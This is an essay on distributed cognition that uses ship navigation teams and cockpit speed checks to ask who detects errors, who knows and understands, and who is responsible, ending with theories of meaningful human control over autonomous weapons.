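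Crews often depart from procedure, according to *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010). Berman sat in on 60 ordinary flights at three airlines and recorded 899 departures from procedure, however minor. The crews corrected or discussed only 18 percent of them. Pilots left out a required verification 113 times, and someone caught the omission only once. One of the two most common checklist lapses was to give the answer, such as "set and cross-checked", without looking at the item, which made it seem that the pilot had checked it.

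These figures make crews look worse than they were. The crews probably departed from procedure in well under one percent of the many small actions that a flight involves. In the flights that Dismukes and Berman examined for consequences, 89 percent of the lapses had no visible effect. But the figures undermine the assumption that each additional check adds a full layer of protection. If nobody notices when a colleague skips a check, the crew may believe it has protection that it lacks.

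Rank seems to matter too. When monitoring, captains caught 28 percent of the other pilot's lapses, while first officers caught 12 percent. A first officer may be reluctant to correct the captain, who is legally in command whichever of them is flying. The value of a check can therefore depend on the relationship between two people, which a diagram of where the numbers go would not show.

Crews also make serious mistakes with speeds at take-off. In *How a cockpit calculates its speeds*, Henriqson, van Winsen, Saurin and colleagues (2011) studied 22 events in which the calculation went wrong, along with documents, interviews and flight observations. They found that the representations in a cockpit are always incomplete, and they attributed the weakness to interactions between people and equipment rather than to either alone. This fits the example of the wrong card, where the crew can end up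 with the wrong speeds even if each pilot copies the numbers correctly.

### Whose memory is it?

Hutchins thinks speed bugs are part of how the cockpit remembers its speeds. Pilots and psychologists commonly call them a memory aid, which he considers a mistake because it credits the pilot with something the whole cockpit does. A pilot who uses speed bugs has no better memory than one who doesn't, and is doing a different and easier task.

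Part of this disagreement is about words. A shopping list is ordinarily called a memory aid, although it doesn't improve anyone's memory, and speed bugs are surely an aid in the same sense. They may also improve the pilots' own memory, although Hutchins denies it. He himself says that reading, saying, hearing and setting the speeds gives both pilots plenty of chances to learn them.

His positive claim is stronger. To explain why the slats came out at the right speed after ten minutes of radio calls and other work, we have to mention the marker, but we may not need to mention anyone's memory of the number 227. The marker also changes which mistakes are likely. Nowinski, Holbrook and Dismukes found that about 6 percent of a random sample of 1,299 reports to a US aviation safety database described pilots' memory failures. One recurring theme was the absence of a cue. A needle approaching a marker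 is a cue, and an interruption that would make a pilot forget a number doesn't move the marker. But a misplaced marker also stays where it is. Philosophers dispute whether any of this counts as memory or knowledge in the full sense.

Roth, Mavin and Munro (2015), in *How a cockpit forgets speeds (and speed-related events)*, object that Hutchins's account misses much of what pilots know with their bodies. They drew on simulator sessions, including some in which pilots talked through their actions or later commented on recordings. They argue that much of flying consists of practised sequences of movement, and that a pilot who flies more than one kind of aircraft may begin a sequence that belongs to the other cockpit. The crew could then miss a speed even if all the cards and markers were correct. Hutchins does count the pilots as part of the cockpit, so this need not refute him. But it suggests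 that studying the visible representations, which he found convenient, leaves out the pilots' practised movements as well as their memory for numbers.

In a study of a DC-9 cockpit, *A socio-technical analysis of functional properties in a joint cognitive system*, Adriaensen, Patriarca and colleagues (2019) go further than Hutchins by treating instruments and other artefacts as agents with functions of their own. This is a reasonable way to trace where a number came from and how it changed form, but it is less helpful for understanding how the crew with the wrong card might discover its mistake. The card for 112,000 pounds and the display reading 121,600 are inches apart, and together they contain enough information to show that the speeds are wrong. But neither can compare the two weights, so the mistake will stand until one of the pilots compares them.

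## What does each member of the navigation team understand?

In a cockpit, a wrong speed card can sit inches from the display that contradicts it until a pilot compares the two. A ship's navigation team has more people who could catch a mistake, but most of them see only a small part of the work. To judge whether somebody should have noticed a bad fix, we need to know what each member understands. Hutchins's studies can seem to support any of three claims about this, and it is easy to slide from one to another:

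- No one performs the whole computation at the time.
- No one knows how to do all the jobs.
- Even the pooled understanding of the members, meaning everything they know put together, would not explain the result.

If only the first claim is true, somebody aboard may still know enough to recognise a bad fix, and we can ask why he didn't. If no one knows how to do all the jobs, a mistake might go unnoticed even though a conversation between the right people could expose it. If their pooled understanding is also insufficient, even that conversation would not help.

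Ships provide very good evidence for the first claim, since several people share the work of each position fix near a port. But on the open sea, one sailor does all of it. The team divides the work near port because one person couldn't finish it in time, though one person can still understand the whole task.

### Promotion along the path of the information

The ship evidence mostly counts against the claim that no one knows how to do all the jobs. Bearings pass from the bearing taker to the recorder and then to the plotter, and Seifert and Hutchins noticed that sailors' careers follow the same route. Novices start with the simplest jobs, gathering readings, and move on to the jobs that process them. So a plotter who receives a wrong bearing has usually taken bearings himself and has some idea of how they go wrong. Seifert and Hutchins do not think such teams must have this overlap in knowledge,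 and apparently nobody designed it.

They illustrate its value with a novice navigator's mistake. At noon his ship was directly west of the harbour entrance, and someone asked him how far west it could go and still be back by 1600. He measured how far the ship could travel in an hour, marked off four of those lengths from the harbour entrance, and reached a point far west of the ship. A more experienced quartermaster, an enlisted sailor who specialises in navigation, was watching and pointed out that the ship would have to turn back before that point to return by 1600.

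Suppose, using invented numbers, that the ship makes 10 knots and is 16 nautical miles out. The trip home takes 1.6 hours, leaving 2.4 of the four hours. The ship can sail west for half of that time, covering another 12 miles, and should turn round at 1312. The novice's point is 40 miles from the harbour, so the ship would reach it at 1424 and be home at 1824, nearly two and a half hours late. His point was exactly four hours from home, but he had left out the time the ship would need to reach it. Seifert and Hutchins suggest that he had started by solving a more familiar problem, how far the ship is from a given place, and did not know how to get from there to a recommended course. Someone who knew the method could see from the marks on the chart that the answer was wrong and which step was missing.

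Hunt also mentions, in *Shared Understanding*, a review of research on how groups share knowledge, that the experienced plotter may help a new bearing taker find a landmark. The open layout of the bridge lets the plotter, the recorder and the keeper of the deck log learn from one another. According to AcaWiki, Hutchins's 1990 chapter mainly argues that this distribution of knowledge keeps the team working well when a member fails.

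However, the overlap runs mainly in one direction. The plotter can do the bearing taker's job, but a bearing taker in his first month cannot do the plotter's. Fewer people are qualified to recognise an error that occurs further along the path, so a mistake by the most experienced person on the bridge may be the hardest for anyone else to catch. Officers generally join the Navy as officers, so the navigator may never have taken bearings himself. If the fix is wrong, he is responsible, but one of the enlisted men he supervises may better understand how the error happened.

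Novices do learn something about the work beyond their own jobs. In his review of *Cognition in the Wild*, Latour quotes Hutchins's remark that a novice who understands the social relations on the bridge has a partial model of the calculation. A recorder knows that he has to wait for the bearing takers and that the plotter is waiting for him, so he knows the order of the steps even if he cannot carry out the next one.

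Seifert and Hutchins inferred what sailors knew mainly from the jobs they had held and what they said at work, a reasonable but indirect method. In a later paper, Hutchins acknowledges that critics have faulted *Cognition in the Wild* for saying so little about the people in it. We can be fairly confident that a plotter knows how to take a bearing, but it is much harder to tell whether a particular plotter understood why a faulty compass puts the ship outside the triangle.

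### What it takes to notice an error

Seifert and Hutchins became interested in error only while observing navigation teams at work. They give no count of the errors in their 1988 report or their 1989 conference paper, so "virtually all" is their most precise statement of the share that the teams corrected.

A team can make many errors and let very few through, as some invented figures show. A team that fixes the ship's position every three minutes from three bearings takes 60 bearings an hour. If one bearing in 20 is wrong, the team makes three errors an hour, and about 14 percent of fixes contain at least one (1 − 0.95³). If the team catches 95 percent of the errors, one gets through about every seven hours. Someone who saw only the finished chart of a ship entering port would probably think nobody had made a mistake.

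The researchers could also have missed errors that the team missed. Hutchins was an experienced navigator and could review recordings, which must have helped him catch misheard numbers and bad arithmetic. But a recording would not reveal a compass that was slightly off all morning. The finding that teams corrected virtually all of their errors is therefore most reliable for slips that somebody on board could have seen or heard.

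Seifert and Hutchins write that a person needs access, knowledge, attention and perspective to detect an error. If a bearing taker reads 003 when the landmark is at 000, nobody else has direct access to the mistake, because only he can see the scale. The plotter gets indirect access when he draws the three lines and they form a large triangle. He knows to expect a small one, so he can tell that something is wrong. He is also almost certain to pay attention to the triangle, because he has to mark the fix inside it.

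People pay attention less reliably when they are checking work that is not their own. Seifert and Hutchins found that team members caught many errors just by watching their colleagues, and that each man seemed to take responsibility for every part of the job he could help with. But when the team gets busy, people may make more mistakes while having less attention to spare for anyone else's. Working within earshot helps them notice errors but also distracts them.

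Perspective means how a person thinks about what is in front of him. Seifert and Hutchins observe that bearing takers often behave like "meter readers". Suppose a ship is heading north and a lighthouse stands directly off its right side. The bearing should be about 090, and anyone picturing directions would see that 190 puts the lighthouse almost behind the ship. A bearing taker who only reads the digits may report 190 without noticing the error. The plotter is much less likely to miss the error, because he has to draw the bearing line.

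Seifert and Hutchins suggest helping the bearing takers think about directions too, by adding a picture of the full 360-degree circle to the sight, which showed only part of the scale. But they also note that a bearing taker who knows what the reading ought to be may be influenced by it. If he expects 090 and the scale is at 093, he might read 090. The plotter would then get a number that partly reflects the bearing taker's guess about the ship's position, when the plotter needs an independent measurement to test his own guess. So there is some advantage in a bearing taker who doesn't think too much about what the number means, and a team doesn't necessarily get safer as each member comes to understand more.

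On some ships, one person's whole job is to check the others' work. This "evaluator" is a qualified navigator who watches the procedure and judges the quality of the fixes, including how well they match the world outside, without doing any of the calculating. He has the access and knowledge needed to find errors, and he can give the work his full attention. But the team loses a skilled worker and may make more errors as a result, and the evaluator may catch an error later than someone doing the work would have. He also depends on what he can see. If a bearing taker misreads the scale and then turns his sight to another landmark, the evaluator has only the same written number as everyone else.

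The four conditions come from watching teams at work, and nobody tested them by removing one and seeing whether errors got through. The first three are plausibly necessary, since a person cannot catch an error they have no sign of, could not recognise, or are not paying attention to. The fourth, perspective, seems mainly to affect which errors a person is likely to catch. Seifert and Hutchins say they know of no way to measure the trade-offs.

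Even so, the conditions help us decide whom to blame, because they are close to the ones we apply when we say that someone should have known. A plotter who ignores a large triangle has no obvious excuse. The recorder who wrote down 003 heard the number correctly and had no particular reason to doubt it. The bearing taker falls in between because he knew enough to question an absurd reading, but his job gave him little reason to think about it.

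Some error is also unavoidable because experienced sailors leave and their replacements have to learn much of the job by doing it. When someone corrects a bearing taker over the phone, others who are listening can learn from it, including men who will later have to catch the same mistake. They learn less when the correction is only a complaint or an order to do better. The person who spots the error may be too busy with his own task to explain it, so the shared knowledge that protects the team tends to be hardest to pass on when the team is under the most pressure.

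### When more talk makes things worse

If each person knows something the others don't, an obvious remedy is for them to talk more. Hutchins tested this idea with computer simulations published in 1991. He was interested in confirmation bias, the tendency to hold on to one's first interpretation and ignore or explain away evidence against it.

Each simulated person was a network of connected beliefs. Smart, Sycara and Richardson illustrate this with a medical example in *Exploring the Dynamics of Collective Cognition*. One node stands for the belief that a patient has a bacterial throat infection, another for a viral one, and others for symptoms. Beliefs that fit together strengthen each other, so swollen lymph nodes support the bacterial diagnosis. Conflicting beliefs, such as the two diagnoses, weaken each other. The program starts with some initial information and lets these influences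 spread until the network settles on a set of beliefs that fit together reasonably well. These beliefs then support each other, so a single new symptom may not be enough to change them.

Hutchins then connected several networks so they could influence one another. Hunt reports that Hutchins varied the outside evidence, which networks communicated with each other, what they communicated about, when they did so, and how strongly they influenced one another. Without communication, networks often reached different interpretations if they differed in their connections between beliefs, their evidence or their starting point. Smart and colleagues write that when the networks communicated from the start, the group usually showed a more extreme confirmation bias than isolated networks did.

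In extracts from his book, which a blog reposted as *The Commonsense Architecture of Group Intelligence* (2020), Hutchins describes restarting the same community of networks with more persuasive members each time. The networks moved quickly in groups to one of the available interpretations and then responded only slightly to further evidence. He concluded that more communication is not always better than less.

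A much simpler model than Hutchins's shows how this can happen. Six people each favour interpretation A or interpretation B. Everyone gives a weight of 1 to the view they already hold and a weight of *p*, for persuasiveness, to the average opinion of the other five, counting A as +1 and B as −1. Someone who favours A will then change their mind only if the evidence for B is stronger than:

1 + *p* × average opinion of the others

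Suppose four people favour A, two favour B, and there is no evidence yet. Each of the two who favour B hears four colleagues for A and one for B, an average of 0.6. If *p* is 0.5, the pull towards A is only 0.3, and they stick with B. If *p* is 2, the pull is 1.2, and both switch to A. Everyone now agrees, and it would take evidence stronger than 3 to change anyone's mind. In the divided group, with *p* at 0.5, evidence of just over 1.1 would have won over the people who favoured A. The unanimous group is almost three times as hard to correct, although its members have learned nothing about the world and have only treated each other's conclusions as evidence.

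Keeping people apart also has a drawback, since a group that preserves many interpretations may struggle to reach a decision. Hutchins found that a vote does not always produce the result that further discussion would have. Another common solution is to let one person decide. In further extracts, reposted as *Communications’ Role in Hierarchy* (2020), he compares two ways of doing so. If the others cannot get their views to the person in charge, the group's decision is just that person's decision, and the group gains nothing from its wider search. He gives the example of a ship collision in which someone in the group had interpreted the situation correctly, but the person with authority never heard that interpretation. If the others report to the person in charge but not to one another, that person can follow the balance of their opinions as it shifts.

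The bearing takers' arrangement is closer to this last one. They report numbers to the recorder and the plotter and don't try to persuade each other where the ship is. So the plotter gets three readings that nobody has adjusted to agree, and he can see from the triangle when they disagree.

It is less clear how far to trust the simulations. In a handbook chapter on such models, Zollman (2025) points out that we can remove confirmation bias from a model to see how it affects the group, but we can't ask people in an experiment to stop having it. However, a model's results may depend on details of how it was built. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor found in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2015) that some well-known results favouring less connected groups did not hold when they changed the models' parameters. Those models were different from Hutchins's, so this doesn't refute him,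 but it is a good reason not to assume that cutting communication generally helps.

Real people can also look for more evidence. A plotter who distrusts a bearing, for example, can ask for it again. Smart and colleagues admit that their simulation leaves this out, and Hutchins's networks seem to leave it out too. Hutchins says only that "perhaps" communication among real people could become rich enough to cause such a severe bias. He cites a 1982 study by Buckhout in which groups of witnesses to the same crime described the suspect together. Their descriptions were more complete than those of individuals but included significantly more wrong details, which suggests that people who pool their knowledge may pool their mistakes too.

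### Is there anything that no member could understand?

The remaining claim, that even the members' pooled understanding would not explain the result, is false for an ordinary fix. The bearing takers can explain the readings, the plotter can explain the lines, and an experienced quartermaster could probably explain both. If the compass has an error that nobody suspects, their pooled understanding will not explain why the fix is wrong. But in that case the crew lack a fact about the compass, and one of them could easily understand the problem once he learned that fact.

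The best case for the claim is the breakdown on the Palau, where the plotter and the recorder found an efficient way to share the arithmetic without planning it. Perhaps neither could have explained the arrangement at the time. Yet Hutchins pieced together an explanation from the recordings, and the two men might have done the same by talking it over afterwards. Their pooled understanding might still have been incomplete, but only if they had changed their habits without noticing, and an outsider could still work out what they had done.

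Hutchins makes a bolder suggestion in a passage that Latour quotes in the symposium with Keller and Bazerman. Because a society is organised differently from a mind, he writes, there may be "interpsychological functions that can never be internalized by any individual", meaning functions that people carry out together but that no one can learn to carry out alone. He builds on the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who held that every higher mental function begins as a relation between people, and that a person only later learns to carry it out alone.

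A critic who reviewed Hutchins's book in the Bactra Review thinks Vygotsky's premise is unsupported. Counting on one's fingers happens outside the head, but it isn't social. People also need a lot of mental equipment before they can relate to anyone else, and it cannot all have come from earlier relations. The critic adds that only historical evidence could show that a mental process started outside the head, and that Hutchins does not look for such evidence in the history of navigation, even for position-fixing.

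These objections damage Vygotsky's theory more than Hutchins's suggestion, which needs only the weaker idea that groups can do some things that individuals can't. That idea is surely right, since one person can't read bearings from both sides of a ship at the same moment, and would find it hard to sincerely believe two rival interpretations at once, as a divided group can. But a person can understand a function without being able to perform it alone. Any competent plotter can explain why the team needs a bearing taker on each side of the ship, and Hutchins could explain how his simulated groups went wrong, though no single network in them could.

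## Does a system that computes also know or understand?

When people do together what none of them could do alone, we might describe the group as we would a person. A navigation team computes the ship's position, so we might say that the team knows the position, and that a team that keeps getting it right understands navigation. This matters because blame has an epistemic condition. If the team itself knows and understands, perhaps it can be at fault even when none of its members is.

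Hutchins's answer is at least partly yes. He says he is not speaking metaphorically when he describes a ship's bridge in mental terms. The philosopher Vaesen quotes his reason in *Giere’s (in)appropriation of distributed cognition*. People modelled the computer on organised groups, and psychologists then modelled their description of the individual mind on the computer, so Hutchins thinks the vocabulary suited groups from the start. Blomberg finds that Hutchins credits the team with perception, memory, self-reflection and confirmation bias.

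### From computing to knowing

The navigation team does compute, on any reasonable use of the word. The philosopher of science Ronald Giere proposes a fairly strict test. According to Giere, in *The Role of Computation in Scientific Cognition*, there is no computation without symbols and rules for transforming them. If someone drops a ball from a height *h*, its height after *t* seconds is about:

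y = h − ½gt²

Here *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared, so a ball dropped from 20 metres is about 15 metres up after one second. We can compute that height, but the ball doesn't compute anything as it falls. The bearing taker and the plotter pass the test, because the first turns a direction into digits and the second follows rules to turn those digits into a line. Giere thinks the word "computation" fits a particle physics experiment less well, because most of the experiment is an ordinary physical process until a computer digitises the result.

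Toon (2014), in *Friends at last?*, points out that describing a computation presupposes that its symbols already have meaning. "045" is a direction because navigators use it as one, and the rules for adding numbers don't explain why. Toon also notes that the same computation can run on different hardware. For example, the ship's phone talkers hold a message until its recipient is free to listen, and a silicon circuit could do that job.

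If engineers replaced the whole team in this way, post by post, until cameras took the bearings and software drew the lines, the computation would be the same as before. Even with everyone aboard asleep, the machine's memory would contain the ship's correct position, and we might say that the machine "knows" it, as we say that a phone knows the time. Vaesen describes a weak sense of the word, in which knowing something is just having true information, and he expects that even strict philosophers would allow instruments to know things in that sense. A system that computes the right answer then also knows it. But a chart in a locked drawer "knows" where the rocks are in the same sense, and we mean a different kind of knowledge when we ask what someone knew in order to decide whether they are to blame.

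### Giere's case for keeping knowledge with people

In *Scientific Cognition as Distributed Cognition*, Giere accepts distributed cognition but rejects distributed knowing. He borrows an example from the psychologists James McClelland and David Rumelhart. Few people can multiply 456 by 789 in their heads, but on paper they need only the products of single digits. They write down three rows, 4,104, 3,648 and 3,192, each shifted one place further left, and add them to get 359,784. The person and the paper do the multiplication together, but only the person comes to know the answer. Giere likewise says that on the ship, only the navigator at the chart, and perhaps his assistant, knows the fix until somebody announces it.

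Giere's main example is the Hubble Space Telescope. Its detectors, computers and relay satellites each alter the signal a little before an image reaches an astronomer, and no number of people could make the image without this equipment. Giere therefore treats the instruments and the astronomers as one cognitive system. In *Computation and Agency in Scientific Cognition* (2003), he calls it a hybrid of physical, computational and human parts. In *The Role of Agency in Distributed Cognitive Systems* (2006), he argues that only the humans in it are agents.

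A system like this needs a boundary. Giere, who had studied a particle accelerator in Indiana that ran on electricity from coal, thinks the coal mines in Montana are not part of the system that gathers the data, because the electricity lets the machine run without affecting which result comes out. A computer in Montana that processed the data would be part of it. Toon mentions that Giere even includes distant galaxies when their gravity bends light on its way to Hubble. By this rule, the Palau's gyrocompass is part of the team's cognitive system and its steam plant is not, even though the gyrocompass failed when the steam did. The rule identifies what can change the result, but it doesn't determine who should be held responsible for it.

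Consiglio and Martínez Manrique (2021), in *Cognición distribuida*, present Giere's reasons for not saying that the whole system knows. He treats "cognition" as a technical term, which scientists may extend if it helps them explain something. But "mind" and "belief" belong to our everyday idea of a human agent, and applying one of these words to a whole system creates pressure to apply the others. For example, a person who multiplies two large numbers on a desktop computer may later regret forgetting the answer, but it would be very odd to say that the person and the computer regret it together.

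Giere also claims that we can explain just as much if we attribute knowledge only to individual people. To explain how a navigation team fixes a ship's position, we describe who took each bearing, how the numbers reached the chart and what the plotter drew. Adding that the team then knew the position seems to explain nothing more. For results that no one person could have produced, Giere suggests impersonal wording, such as "this experiment has shown that...". Scientists who know that the apparatus and their colleagues are reliable can then each claim to know the result.

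Giere takes the same view of moral responsibility. F. Allan Hanson had proposed that all the people and artefacts that together produce an outcome share responsibility for it. In *Human moral responsibility is moral responsibility enough*, Giere (2008) replies that an object can be causally necessary for an outcome without being responsible for it. A faulty compass may be as necessary to a grounding as the plotter was, but blaming it would be pointless.

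The claim about explanation is convincing for an ordinary fix, because somebody ends up knowing the answer, but it is harder to assess when nobody does. In the invented hospital case, two groups of staff each knew one of two facts that together meant patients were in danger. A newspaper report that "the hospital knew" may be true of each fact separately. On Giere's view, nobody knew that the patients were in danger, which seems right, but this leaves open whether somebody should have put the two facts together.

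### Vaesen's objection

Vaesen thinks Giere's position is unstable. If only people can know things, he argues, the Hubble system splits into two. He starts from how engineers break a machine down into parts. A watch keeps time, but none of its parts does. Each part does something else, and together they make the watch keep time. If one part did the whole job by itself, the others would have no share in it. Producing knowledge with Hubble has roughly four steps:

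1. Capture the data.
2. Send the data to Earth.
3. Put the data into a form that people can use.
4. Turn the data into knowledge.

If only people can know things, the fourth step happens entirely in the astronomer. The whole system was supposed to produce the knowledge, but on this view the telescope only supplies data and the astronomer produces the knowledge. This is the traditional picture of a scientist using an instrument, which Giere wanted to replace. Vaesen sees three options. We can allow that artefacts produce knowledge, redefine scientific knowledge, or keep the traditional picture until someone shows that distributed cognition explains more. He recommends the third for now.

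His argument treats the final step as the whole job, but the two seem different. The astronomer turns images into knowledge, while the whole system turns starlight into knowledge. Vaesen would answer that the human agent makes the difference between correct data and knowledge. That may be so, but the data must first be correct. A careful plotter whose compass is three degrees off will reason as well as ever and still form a false belief about the ship's position. Whether he knows the position therefore depends on the compass as well as on him, although only he can be said to know it.

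Giere's reply to Vaesen concerns the parity principle, Clark and Chalmers's idea that a process outside the head is cognitive if we would call it cognitive inside the head. Vaesen's version treats people and artefacts as equivalent and implies that a distributed cognitive system must have cognitive states of its own. In *Distributed Cognition as Human Centered although not Human Bound*, Giere (2011) replies that Vaesen has misread the principle, and that he, Giere, rejects it anyway.

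Rhee (2017), in *Can Scientific Cognition Be Distributed?*, finds this reply inadequate, though he takes the opposite side and thinks Giere is too attached to the traditional idea of the mind. Consiglio and Martínez Manrique defend Giere against the charge of individualism. They argue that the people in his systems have no privileged role in producing knowledge and are special only because we ascribe beliefs and agency to them. But they find his distinction between "cognitive" and "mental" rather arbitrary, since scientists use the cognitive to explain the mental.

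Whether Giere or Vaesen is right matters little for questions of blame, because the astronomer is the knower both on Giere's view and on the traditional view that Vaesen falls back on. Whole systems would become candidates for blame only if they could know things in a full sense, as some sociologists and philosophers believe they can.

### Experiments and teams as knowers

The sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina studied particle physics at CERN, the European laboratory where an experiment can last for years and involve hundreds of people. In passages from her book *Epistemic Cultures* that Giere quotes, she argues that no individual or small group could produce the results, and that the experiment has therefore replaced the individual as the knower. She even writes that the reports physicists exchange give an experiment "a sort of consciousness". In the molecular biology laboratories she compared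 with CERN, the individual scientist is still the knower.

Giere agrees with her about how the knowledge comes about, but rejects her view that some special subject must have it. Measuring a particle's mass may take hundreds of people and an enormous detector, but any one of those people can then read the result and know the mass.

It is harder to say who knows a result when it depends on so many specialisms that no one physicist can vouch for all of it. The philosopher Duncan Pritchard has suggested that a person knows something only if she takes responsibility for the belief and it is true because of her own abilities. A review of *Socially Extended Epistemology* describes K. Brad Wray's doubts that members of research teams meet both conditions. We could conclude that the team knows what its members don't, or that the conditions are too strict. *Toward a Truly Social Epistemology* supports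 the second conclusion, using Charles Babbage's account of the division of mental labour to argue against requiring people to personally hold the justification for what they know.

S. Orestis Palermos gives a different reason for treating the collaboration as the knower. He argues that when collaborations fail, we should not hold only individuals responsible. Pritchard answers in *Pritchard’s reply to commentaries on ‘Socially Extended Scientific Knowledge’* that weaker kinds of social knowledge can account for most such cases. Palermos may be right about failed collaborations, but because his argument assumes that the group is responsible and infers that it knew something, it can't help anyone find out whether a group can be responsible.

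Latour rejects the idea that cognition needs a knower. In the symposium with Keller and Bazerman, he reads Hutchins as saying that cognition is the movement of representations from one medium to another and has nothing to do with individual minds. He thinks it is meaningful to observe how the plotter combines bearings, chart and orders into a single line, but not to ask what is in the plotter's mind. He also thinks Hutchins is naive to expect better evidence to persuade psychologists, because psychology, he writes, exists "to cram cognition inside an individual mind endowed with consciousness and responsibility". He regards the inner mind as a myth that has become essential to Western life.

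This account could correctly explain why people believe in inner states without showing that they are mistaken. If a plotter marks a fix in the middle of a very large triangle, we want to know whether he noticed that the triangle was too large. There may be evidence either way, such as whether he asked for the bearings again. If it were meaningless to ask whether he noticed, we would have no basis for either blaming or clearing him.

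*Socially distributed cognitive agency* (Kiverstein and Newsome, 2012) examines a dispute between Hutchins and Andy Clark. Clark holds that a cognitive system always centres on a living organism, even when it includes tools. Hutchins sees the individual brain as part of a larger network of people who follow shared practices. Kiverstein and Newsome argue that the two disagree about whether culture only causes what brains do or also partly constitutes it. A pencil line, for example, counts as a line of position only because the practice of navigation exists, just as handing over a banknote counts as paying only where there is money. If Hutchins is right, a person's agency depends deeply on society. But the group need not be the agent, since it is still the customer who pays.

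Blomberg tentatively suggests how a group could be an agent, in reply to critics such as Robert Rupert. Rupert argues that the signs passed around a navigation team are not mental representations, though they sometimes prompt such representations in its members. Blomberg proposes looking for representations that guide what the system does without being representations for anyone in it. For example, the bearing takers might hesitate a little when haze hides a landmark, and the plotter might habitually give late bearings less weight. The delay would then carry information about the haze and affect the fix, even though neither the bearing takers nor the plotter had noticed it.

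If none of a team's members were aware of a delay, interviews with them would never reveal it, so researchers would have good reason to study the team as a whole. But the delay would be a weak basis for blaming the team, since it is evidence of group agency only because nobody is aware of it. Blomberg leaves open whether such systems are agents.

Consiglio and Martínez Manrique describe two broader tests for group minds. Under Bryce Huebner's test, a group has a mind only if no central decision-maker collects and uses all the information. Huebner thinks CERN passes. A navigation team probably fails while fixing the ship's position, because every bearing goes to the plotter. Georg Theiner and colleagues ask whether the group is well integrated, acts as a single whole and has abilities that its members lack individually. The navigation team seems to pass this second test, which can justify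 saying that a group has a memory, but not that it is conscious. Because the two tests seem to give different results for Hutchins's central example, it is hard to base a judgement of blame on either.

### Doubts about the vocabulary

Button suspects that the vocabulary causes much of the trouble. In his *Book Review*, he argues that cognitive scientists are already wrong to treat the mind as a computer, and that they will be just as wrong about groups if they apply the same concepts to them. He objects that Hutchins describes the team's work in terms from cognitive science instead of those used on the bridge. Sailors talk about orders, duties and reports, and from these words we can tell who answers to whom. If we call a phone talker an "information buffer", we can still work out when a message arrived, but not that he had orders to pass it on.

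Toon raises a problem for Giere's technical use of "cognitive". If a system is cognitive whenever it produces knowledge or representations, then calling the navigation team cognitive means only that it produces positions, which nobody doubted. If the word keeps something like its usual meaning, someone has to show that what goes on between the sailors resembles remembering or reasoning. Toon doubts that the extended mind thesis can establish this. Unlike Otto with his notebook, the plotter cannot always get a report when he wants one, and he sometimes questions the reports he gets. His questions also help the team catch errors, so a team in which he trusted every report might well navigate worse.

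### What understanding adds

Even if a team could know the ship's position in the full sense, it might not understand how to find that position. A common philosophical view is that a person understands something when she grasps how its parts depend on each other. Being able to answer "what if" questions about unfamiliar cases is a good sign that she does.

The magnetic compass gives a simple example. In the earlier calculation, the two corrections to the compass reading, 3 degrees for deviation and 14 for variation, came to 17. Imagine a recorder who has simply learned to add 17. His answer is correct and his method works on this course, so he arguably knows the heading. Then the ship turns, and the compass shows 008. The variation is still 14, but suppose the table gives a deviation of only 1 degree east for the new heading. The true heading is then:

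008 + 1 + 14 = 023

The recorder adds 17 and gets 025. Every bearing he works out will be two degrees too high, and a line drawn from a landmark two nautical miles away will miss the ship by about 140 yards. Before the turn, he and a colleague who understood the correction would have given the same answer, but only the colleague could have said that adding 17 would give the wrong answer after the turn.

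The Palau's team kept producing fixes after the gyrocompass failed, and it found an efficient way to share the arithmetic. If understanding is just the ability to keep getting things right when conditions change, the team itself had some. But the men could correct the magnetic compass readings only because somebody aboard already knew that such readings need correcting. The way they divided and ordered the arithmetic, which nobody planned, would have worked just as smoothly with the wrong value for the compass's deviation.

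Computing, knowing and understanding therefore come apart on the bridge, as they do for these typical cases:

| | Part in computing the fix | Knows the position? | Understands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bearing taker | Reads a direction | Not until someone tells him | How a sighting can go wrong |
| Plotter | Draws and judges the lines | Yes, usually first | How the fix depends on the bearings, the landmarks and the compass |
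| Captain | Usually none | Yes, once he has the report | What the ship can safely do from there |
| Whole team with its instruments | All of it | In the weak sense of having the information | What its members understand, or could work out together |

A plotter's understanding might lead him to distrust a fix before he can explain why. Bazerman writes in the symposium with Keller that experienced navigators develop a bodily sense of the ship's orientation and motion, which lets them feel that there is an error somewhere in the readings or calculations.

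The captain can know the position without computing anything, if he has good reason to trust the plotter. Most of his "what if" questions are about the ship's movements, such as whether there will be room to turn if he waits another minute. But he also has to decide how much room to leave in case the fix is wrong. For that he needs some of the plotter's understanding of how fixes fail, including that a compass error can mean the ship is outside the triangle formed by the plotted lines, even when the triangle looks ordinary.

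Vaesen imagines an instrument that takes pictures, does all the calculations and writes a brilliant report on the age of the universe. He says that on Giere's assumptions the report becomes knowledge only when a scientist approves it. Vaesen's example was hypothetical when he published it in 2011, but AI systems now write research papers. A scientist who has good reason to trust such a system may well come to know that its conclusion is true. But approving the conclusion does not make her understand how it depends on the data, so she might be unable to say which faults in the data would have changed it.

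## Who must understand an autonomous system for someone to be responsible?

A scientist can approve an AI system's conclusion without understanding how it depends on the data, and an army officer can deploy an autonomous weapon without understanding when it will fail. Once launched, such a weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. In the debate over whether to ban these weapons, many governments and campaigners have insisted on meaningful human control, meaning control that keeps people responsible for what a system does.

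*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) notes that policymakers and designers had no detailed theory of what "meaningful human control" meant, and proposes one. Putting a person somewhere in the process isn't enough. Someone whose job is to press a button whenever a light comes on takes part in every attack, but may know too little to judge any of them. The theory has two necessary conditions, and the second, the tracing condition, is about who has to understand the system.

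### From controlling oneself to controlling a machine

Both conditions come from a theory of how people control their own actions. In 1998 the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argued that a person is responsible for an action only if she has "guidance control" over it, which requires that the mechanism that produced her decision respond well enough to reasons. A man with agoraphobia may see that someone in the street needs help and still be unable to leave the house, so he lacks this kind of control.

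The decision-making mechanism must also be the person's own, which rules out decisions produced by brainwashing. She makes it her own by seeing that her choices affect the world and that others may react to her morally because of them, and by having good evidence for both beliefs. Someone who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin has made the coin part of how she decides, so she can't blame it for the result.

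Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turn each half of guidance control into a condition on autonomous systems. The tracking condition requires a system's behaviour to vary with the relevant people's moral reasons and the facts that bear on those reasons. For example, if a commander wants to spare children, the weapon must not fire when children are at the target.

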